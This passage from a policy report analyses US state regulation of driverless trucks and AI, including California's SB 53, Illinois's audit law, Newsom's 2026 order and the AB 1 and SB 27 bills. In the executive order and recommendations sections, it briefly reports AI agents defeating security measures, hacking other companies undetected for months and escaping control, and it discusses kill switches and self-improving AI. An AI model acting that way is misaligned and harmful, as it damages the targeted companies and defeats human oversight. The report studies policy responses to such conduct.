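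Legislators had reasons to doubt the DMV as a regulator. According to *AB 316*, a March 2023 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the DMV had never suspended or revoked a permit because of how a company's vehicles behaved. Its only suspension was of a company that had not promptly reported suspending test drivers who got traffic tickets in their own cars. The DMV partly answered this criticism a month after the first veto, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

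The first draft of the heavy-vehicle rules appeared eleven months after Newsom promised it and a day after the Legislature passed AB 2286, according to the Teamsters (2024). The DMV adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026, two years and seven months after the first veto.

California's rules for autonomous vehicles are still demanding. A company must test with a driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially, and a heavy vehicle needs 500,000 test miles in each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a "safety case", a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV evaluates the safety case itself, may bring in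 outside experts, and can refuse or revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or operation in bad weather.

These rules are a form of licensing, and they give California more control over driverless trucks than SB 53 gives it over frontier models. Companies must show that their vehicles are safe and report to the state, while officials carry out checks and can stop operations or revoke permits. A failed safety bill can therefore be followed by stronger protection than an enacted one provides, if an agency already has the authority to act. No California agency had comparable authority over AI models when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

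Agency rules are easier to loosen than a statute, though. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom cited a draft that would have restricted heavy autonomous vehicles to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the first test permits, issued to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, bar testing only on roads with limits of 25 or below, with an exception for direct routes. A safety driver still has to be behind the wheel.

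The two approaches also differ in how soon trucks could run without a driver. Testing began in August 2026, so AB 316 would have made the DMV's report due in August 2031. Driverless operation could not have started before about August 2032. Under the DMV's rules, 20 trucks each covering 100,000 miles a year would finish the required million miles in six months, though each new phase also needs a permit.

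Teamsters California sued over the rules on August 5. The union argues that the DMV avoided a full economic assessment by estimating the cost at $5.8 million, when a sound estimate would be almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year. It also says the rules could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 drivers' jobs, according to Riquelmy in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. The DMV had said the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs. The union wants the court to set the rules aside. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expected the dispute to pass to California's next governor.

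### Safety evidence on driverless trucks

Neither side had much evidence about trucks in California, because the state did not allow the vehicles in question on its roads.

Supporters of AB 316 cited robotaxi failures as evidence. San Francisco officials had recorded emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically, sometimes for hours, and the Transportation Committee's staff listed others that drove into a construction zone or got stuck together in the street. The union federation argued that the same faults would be far worse in an 80,000-pound truck, which could cause a mass-casualty crash if it braked suddenly on a freeway. That is plausible, but driving on city streets is much more complicated than driving on a freeway, so the robotaxi record may be a poor guide to how often a truck would fail.

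Companies often cited a federal finding that human error causes 94% of collisions. Staff countered with an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that automated vehicles would avoid only about a third of those crashes unless their makers programmed them to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. The critical event was something entering the truck's lane in 63% of fatal truck crashes, and the truck's own movement or loss of control in only 23%. A computer that brakes faster could help when something enters the lane, but so could automatic emergency braking, which works with a driver in the cab and cut injury crashes by 54% in a federal study.

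The committee also cited RAND's finding that it could take decades of driving to show that autonomous vehicles are safer than people. In 2013, American drivers injured 77 people and killed about one per 100 million miles. Over the million miles California now requires of heavy vehicles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.77 injuries and 0.01 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 46% chance of finishing those miles without injuring anyone and a 99% chance of finishing without killing anyone. To be 95% confident from mileage alone that a fleet kills no more often than people do, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death.

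A clean test record will therefore prove little about fatal crashes, and the DMV will have to rely on the safety case. The arithmetic also weakens the argument for AB 316, because a five-year trial with operators aboard might not have proved much about fatal crashes either. The trial would, however, have shown how often a person had to step in, which happens much more often than a death and so provides more data per mile.

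### Colorado removes the duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those that used them also had to run risk-management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments, notify people and let them appeal.

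Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and lawmakers later postponed it from February to June 2026. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while xAI's lawsuit continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

Colorado's new law drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It keeps notices to consumers, record-keeping and human review, and applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. It also bars a company from using a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly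 Amending the State's AI Law* (2026).

The difference matters because discrimination by software usually shows up only as a pattern across many decisions. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants, half of them over 40, and rejects 400 of the older applicants but only 250 of the younger ones. Under the 2024 act, the employer should have found that gap in its annual assessment and would then have had to act on it. Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant can learn that software influenced the decision and ask for a person to review it, but the reviewer sees only that one application, perhaps with a plausible reason for rejecting it. Ordinary civil rights law still forbids this discrimination, but someone has to discover the pattern before anyone can sue over it.

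The 2024 act never took effect, so legislators dropped the assessments without having seen how they worked in practice. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to concerns about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own. A bipartisan committee recommended the new text, and its members may have been right that the assessments would be costly.

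### Connecticut settles for disclosure

Like Colorado's act, Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 included a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments. After veto threats in two successive years, its author, Senator James Maroney, worked on the 2026 bill, SB 5, with Governor Ned Lamont and Attorney General William Tong. The Senate passed SB 5 by 32 votes to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026).

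SB 5's chatbot rules require much more than publication, but its employment rules, the part closest to SB 2, do not. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, found that the employment rules focus on disclosure, require no risk assessments and do not address algorithmic discrimination. The rules apply to systems that employers start using from October 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce most of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

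SB 5 therefore became law partly because Maroney changed its subject. It was easier to agree on protecting teenagers from chatbots than on making employers check their hiring software. Only a small part of SB 5 serves SB 2's original purpose, so it is at most a partial success for SB 2's aims.

### Virginia gets a new governor but no new law

Virginia's HB 2094, by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, was already narrower than Colorado's law. It applied only where AI was the principal basis for an important decision, left enforcement to the attorney general and set penalties of up to $10,000 for a wilful violation. Companies had to use reasonable care, assess risks, tell people when they used AI and allow appeals. The bill narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025.

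Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's high-risk AI bill on March 24. He objected to "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reported that he put developers' compliance costs at nearly $30 million. Because he objected to the framework itself, the bill's sponsor had little to revise. The legislature let the veto stand.

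The usual alternative to redesigning a vetoed bill is to wait for another governor. In Virginia the wait was short, because Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, took office in January 2026 with her party in control of both chambers. Maldonado had announced in November that she would bring back HB 2094 for healthcare only, with some form of impact assessment. She had also been working with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on provisions that seemed too onerous, such as audits. In Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025), she said that industry did not yet have enough people who could audit AI systems.

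The plan did not produce a law in the 2026 session. In late February, VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that legislators had dropped or postponed most AI bills, and it named no successor to HB 2094. The closest measure it described, by state senator Saddam Azlan Salim, would only have required health insurers to disclose their use of AI in claims decisions. A House committee postponed that bill until 2027.

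The main reason was that Trump's executive order put part of Virginia's federal broadband funding at risk. The state's allocation was close to $1.5 billion, about 50 times Youngkin's estimate of what HB 2094 would cost developers. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, would not advance a bill that might conflict with the order. He also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, so they might have stalled even without the threat to funding. Spanberger's office said it was working with bill authors to account for the federal actions and for her aim of making Virginia the best state for business.

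### Which duties survived

| Duty | Colorado, 2024 act | Virginia, HB 2094 | Colorado, 2026 law | Connecticut, 2026 employment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Impact or risk assessment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal or human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, disclosure only |
| Outcome | Replaced before it took effect | Vetoed | Applies from January 2027 | Applies from October 2027 |

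The redesigned bills kept the duties that a company can carry out for one person at a time and dropped those that would have made it examine its system as a whole. California's workplace law, SB 947, fits this pattern. It requires a person to corroborate individual decisions but does not require testing the software for bias.

### What separates these bills from the successful ones

AB 316 and SB 947 are the closest match. The same union movement backed both, Newsom vetoed the first attempt at each, and both were meant to keep a person in charge of a machine. SB 947 could meet Newsom's objections to its predecessor, SB 7, and still keep the human check, but in the truck bills he objected to the human operator. The cost of human involvement also differed. Checking a decision takes a little of a manager's time, while labour makes up roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, according to research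 the Transportation Committee cited. Requiring a permanent operator would therefore have removed much of the commercial reason for a driverless truck.

The DMV's rules differed from the privacy agency's because they were going to settle the exact question that the truck bills would have taken away from the DMV. Having a regulator at work does not alone explain the different outcomes, since Newsom also complained that SB 7 overlapped with the privacy agency's rules but signed that bill's successor.

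Broad support did not distinguish the groups either. Only six legislators voted against AB 316 and HB 2094 barely passed, but governors vetoed both. The federal threat to broadband money stopped bills in Virginia, but California and Connecticut passed AI laws despite it. Virginia legislators may have cared more about the money or been less sure they wanted the bills.

The breadth of a bill might matter. Colorado's act and HB 2094 covered employers, lenders, hospitals and schools at once, which gave many industries a reason to object, while the browser and chatbot laws affect only a few kinds of company. But SB 947 covers employers in every industry and passed, and with so few cases, one exception puts this explanation in doubt. A better test would follow every technology bill that governors vetoed in a given year, including those that nobody reintroduced and those, like AB 33, that disappeared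 without a vote.

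## Whether dropped provisions come back

A provision that drops out of a successor bill can still become law later, and supporters of narrow laws count on this. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" because the evidence it produces, and the outside evaluators it encourages, should help legislators write better rules. Critics expect a narrow law to use up the political will for a stronger one, as legislators feel they have dealt with the subject and supporters move on. They also expect other states to copy the weak text, as happened in New York, where Governor Hochul used SB 53 to cut down the RAISE Act.

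The first-step view holds that passing a narrow law makes the dropped provisions more likely to pass than they would have been otherwise. Audits and shutdown powers have come back since SB 53 became law, but that supports the view only if SB 53 helped bring them back.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois is the best evidence for the first-step view. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The rest of the act closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers the same models and applies its main duties to the same companies.

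The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the first chamber passed, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company can require them to do so on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy.

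Illinois's audit requirement is close to the one that Wiener added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed that September. Illinois enacted its requirement ten months after California dropped its version, and the Illinois audits start two years earlier than California's would have.

The Illinois audit is weaker than the one in SB 1047. The SB 1047 auditor would have checked whether a developer had met duties set by the state, including being able to shut its models down. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company published what it had to and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The Illinois audit also does not cover the separate section on reporting incidents.

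A company that fails to commission an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. If an audit costs $2 million a year, a company that complied for three years would spend $6 million, while one that refused every audit would risk at most $7 million in fines. If the audit cost $2.5 million, refusing would be cheaper. A large developer probably would not refuse openly, because customers and investors would notice, but the fine adds little to its incentive to comply.

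Illinois shortened the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours, but it also copied a flaw in SB 53 by keeping its definition of such an incident almost word for word. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in Illinois as it did in California.

The Illinois legislature had already passed the bill when members of Congress released their own draft in June, so it apparently acted before the attack on Hugging Face. Pritzker blamed federal inaction for the need to legislate and told reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). SB 53 gave Illinois legislators a text that companies already had to follow, so they could debate what to add. A first step should work this way, although the provision returned in a different state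 from the one that had dropped it, under a governor who had never vetoed it.

### Newsom's executive order

In California, audits came back onto the agenda through Newsom himself. On September 18, 2026, nine days after he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for auditors but do not require developers to hire any, he ordered his officials to study mandatory checks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, covering at least four ideas:

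- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, to audit and evaluate them periodically
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include losses of control

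The order also required the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so developers had no immediate new duties.

Newsom gave his reasons in the order. People had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons. AI agents, sometimes working together, had defeated companies' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. Company leaders had asked for slower development and stricter rules. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, adds that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders had also endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

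Newsom's 2026 order requested audits and a shutdown requirement, both of which were in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. He opened the order with a statistic he had also used to introduce his reasons for the veto, that California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. He had new evidence about the danger, but he cited none about whether audits or kill switches work. The order asked the agency to assess their "technical feasibility and potential efficacy", which he could also have asked it to do in 2024.

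### The November report beside SB 1047

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. Its four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The table compares each of the main recommendations, as summarized by the Governor of California and Lost Coast Outpost, with the nearest provision of SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it.

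| November 2026 recommendation | Nearest provision in SB 1047 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards, set by the state, for all AI developers | Duty of reasonable care, which a court would judge | New |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Annual audit of compliance | Stronger |
| State licences for auditors, which it can revoke | Binding rules for auditors, and fines for misrepresentation | Stronger |
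| Officials, not companies, assign auditors (for consideration) | Developer hired its own auditor | New |
| Critical incidents reported within 48 hours | 72 hours | Stronger |
| More kinds of incident reported | Near misses counted if they raised the risk of critical harm | Restored |
| Developers must show that they can shut a model down | Shutdown capability, covered by the annual audit | Restored |
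| Officials can order an emergency shutdown | Attorney general could ask a court for an injunction | Stronger |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Covered contractors who worked on critical risks | Restored |
| Surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute, with no source of money | Stronger |
| Power to cap AI that designs its own successors | None | New |
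| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI research | None | New |

Three of the twelve recommendations restore something from SB 1047, five go further than it did, and four are new. The new ones on automated research respond to the fear of recursive self-improvement, which played no part in SB 1047. In this process, an AI model designs its successor without human input, the successor designs the next, and people may lose track of what the models can do.

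The recommendations bring back two of the eight SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 dropped, the audit and the shutdown capability. They partly restore a third by letting officials stop a model themselves, but neither summary mentions letting the attorney general claim damages. Both summaries also omit the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the executive's signed statement, the duties on computing providers and the Board of Frontier Models. Strict state standards could serve much of the same purpose as the duty of care and the release ban.

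People who favour licensing and audits therefore got most of what they wanted from the report, while those who favour liability got very little. This fits the summer's incidents. A shutdown order is an obvious response to AI agents that escape and attack another company. A liability rule seems less relevant, even though the threat of having to pay for the damage might have made OpenAI more careful.

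The governor's office chose the favourable reactions in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), but a few are informative. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised. He also pointed out that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors, which the Gujarat pollution experiment suggests is the most important choice. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation to classify companies that spend heavily on AI research as "large" developers whatever their revenue. That would close a gap in SB 53, which exempts well-funded laboratories from its main duties until they have sales.

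### The bills of December 7

Legislators filed bills on December 7, 2026, the day they returned to Sacramento. The one closest to the November report is AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists the bill's main provisions. Mowshowitz's commentary *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations.

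| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | AB 1, filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Spending or revenue test for the main duties | $100 million of computing for one model | $500 million in annual revenue | $100 million a year on frontier AI research |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 24 hours |
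| Outside check | Annual auditor, hired by the developer | None | Evaluators inside the company, assigned by the state |
| Power to stop | Attorney general could ask a court | None in the act | Emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |

AB 1 is stricter than SB 1047 in every row of the table. It would also require a company to report within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Its lower threshold partly addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models.

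State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes well beyond the November report. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would have to publish monthly figures on how they divide computing power between safety research and improving their models, and that independent evaluators would verify the figures. The state could limit the deployment of frontier models and the computing power that companies spend on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, thinks SB 27 could seriously slow AI development, which is its purpose, and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier.

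Other senators went further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require plans for emergency shutdowns. White also mentions a bill on developer liability, so that part of SB 1047, which was missing from the November report, is before the Legislature again.

A bill can lose provisions after it is filed, as SB 53 did when the audits it contained in July 2025 were dropped in September. AB 1 has some advantages that SB 53 lacked. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring it, and Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January and would decide whether to sign it, has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. How much of AB 1 survives won't be clear until the late amendments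 of 2027.

AB 1 is evidence against the critics' claim that winning a law exhausts the people who campaigned for it. Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, is co-sponsoring AB 1 fourteen months after Newsom signed the earlier law. The critics can still point to the 2026 session, the first full year after SB 53, when California legislators passed two laws about frontier auditing but did not require developers to be audited. They filed bills for mandatory audits only after the summer.

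### What brought the provisions back

SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence that would lead to stronger rules. Bauer-Kahan's account of AB 1 suggests that it mostly did not produce that evidence. She writes that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold for reporting to the state, and that much of what people know about them came from companies' voluntary reports. Newsom's order cites no filing under SB 53.

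SB 53 did help in two less direct ways. It set a reporting threshold, which legislators learned was wrong when state officials confirmed that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. It also gave them a law to amend. AB 1 can refer to frameworks, transparency reports and an incident office that already exist, which makes it easier to draft and perhaps less alarming to companies than a new system would be.

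The incidents themselves were probably the main cause in California. Newsom gave them as his reason, and the recommendations match them closely. Congress provides a rough test of this, because it had never passed a narrow frontier law to learn from. Even so, Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, and Democrats were calling for mandatory testing by November. Demand for stronger federal rules therefore grew without a narrow federal law coming first. The comparison is imperfect, since members of Congress could watch California, and some had copied its law into their drafts.

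The lessons may have come from the incidents rather than from the narrow law, and a stronger law might have produced more of them. SB 1047's rule on near misses might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers could have argued about how much the attack raised the risk of critical harm, but the company would at least have had to consider the question within three days.

Companies' changed positions also mattered. OpenAI and several other large developers opposed SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it, but by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would commit to outside monitoring. The timing suggests that this shift made a difference. The attack on Hugging Face was already public when Newsom signed the voluntary auditor laws on September 9, while the industry's call for a slowdown and the alarm around it were new by September 18. The nine-day gap is weaker evidence than it seems,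 though, because the Legislature had already finished those two bills and a governor cannot add requirements to a bill before signing it.

The companies have not accepted everything. Some OpenAI employees have publicly supported AB 1 and SB 27, though they do not speak for the company, and Mowshowitz notes that one of them had doubts about SB 27's limits on computing power. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, called the November report encouraging on the company's behalf. He had helped lead Newsom's first expert group.

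The remaining explanation is ambition. CalMatters describes Newsom as a likely 2028 presidential candidate. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he released the recommendations in Washington, attacked President Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves, and asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Recommending strict rules in November also carried little political risk for him, because his successor will have to negotiate them.

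Ambition does not explain the change by itself, because Newsom was already a national figure when he vetoed these provisions in 2024. The incidents changed what an ambitious governor could gain by supporting them. Knowing that Newsom was ambitious also helps us understand his publicity more than it helps us judge whether the provisions would work, and it does not explain why Illinois had acted earlier.

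### How American drug law grew

American drug law began narrow and grew strict, and its history helps distinguish the effect of a first law from that of a disaster.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly a labelling law. A medicine's label had to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine, and could not misstate the contents. The maker did not have to test the medicine or show that it worked. In 1911, in a case about a supposed cancer remedy, the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not forbid false claims to cure a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

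By 1933, officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew where the act failed. They assembled an exhibit of harmful and useless products that they had no power to remove from sale, which became known as the American Chamber of Horrors. Their allies in Congress introduced a stronger bill that year, but it stalled for five years.

In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA heard about the deaths from doctors, because the company had no duty to report them. The agency could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. In June 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required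 companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The next big change took another 24 years. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959 and wrote a bill that would have required proof that a drug works and, to lower prices, made companies license their patents to competitors. Other senators had weakened the bill by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned what thalidomide had done to children in Europe. That October, Congress passed a stronger version that required proof of efficacy and made companies wait for FDA approval.

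Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the FDA had already kept it off the American market using the safety review established in 1938, so the disaster did not show that efficacy rules were necessary. It did help to pass an efficacy requirement that Kefauver had ready for other reasons. His patent provision did not come back, and drug companies still do not have to license their patents to competitors on the terms he proposed. The parallel with California is close, since the audits and the shutdown power returned while the duty of care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases stayed out of the November report.

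The history of drug regulation partly supports each side. The narrow law of 1906 gave officials the experience to say what was wrong with it and help write its replacement, as supporters of first steps would expect. But the officials failed to persuade Congress for five years, until deaths from a poisoned medicine led it to act within months. People also die when lawmakers wait for a disaster. The 1938 safety rule would probably have kept the medicine off the market if Congress had passed it in 1933, because even basic animal tests would have revealed the danger.

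### Cosmetics and cigarettes

The same 1938 act also took a first step towards regulating cosmetics, partly because an eyelash dye had blinded a woman, but it treated them much more leniently than drugs. Cosmetics companies did not have to register with the FDA, prove to it that their products were safe or tell it about injuries, and the FDA could not order a recall. Apart from rules on colour additives, that remained broadly true for 84 years, until December 2022. The act also accepted a printed warning on some hair dyes in place of the usual ban on harmful ingredients, and that exception is still in force.

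The lack of a reporting duty helps explain the delay. In 2016 the FDA was investigating 127 reports that WEN, a brand of hair conditioner, made people's hair fall out. Its inspectors then found that the companies behind it had received more than 21,000 complaints, which they had no obligation to pass on. The 2022 law finally required cosmetics companies to report serious injuries within 15 business days.

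Drug companies, by contrast, had to send the FDA a file on every new drug from 1938, so its reviewers kept learning what companies did and did not know. Cosmetics also rarely kill many people at once, so they never had a disaster like thalidomide. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more. Like drug law, SB 53 requires regular summaries of companies' risk assessments, but its incident rules are closer to the old cosmetics law because they leave out most failures that happen before anyone is hurt.

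A narrow law can be written to prevent stricter ones. The federal law that put a one-line warning on cigarette packs in 1966 also stopped states from requiring more, and Congress did not give the FDA power over tobacco products until 2009. A federal AI law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would block AB 1 in the same way.
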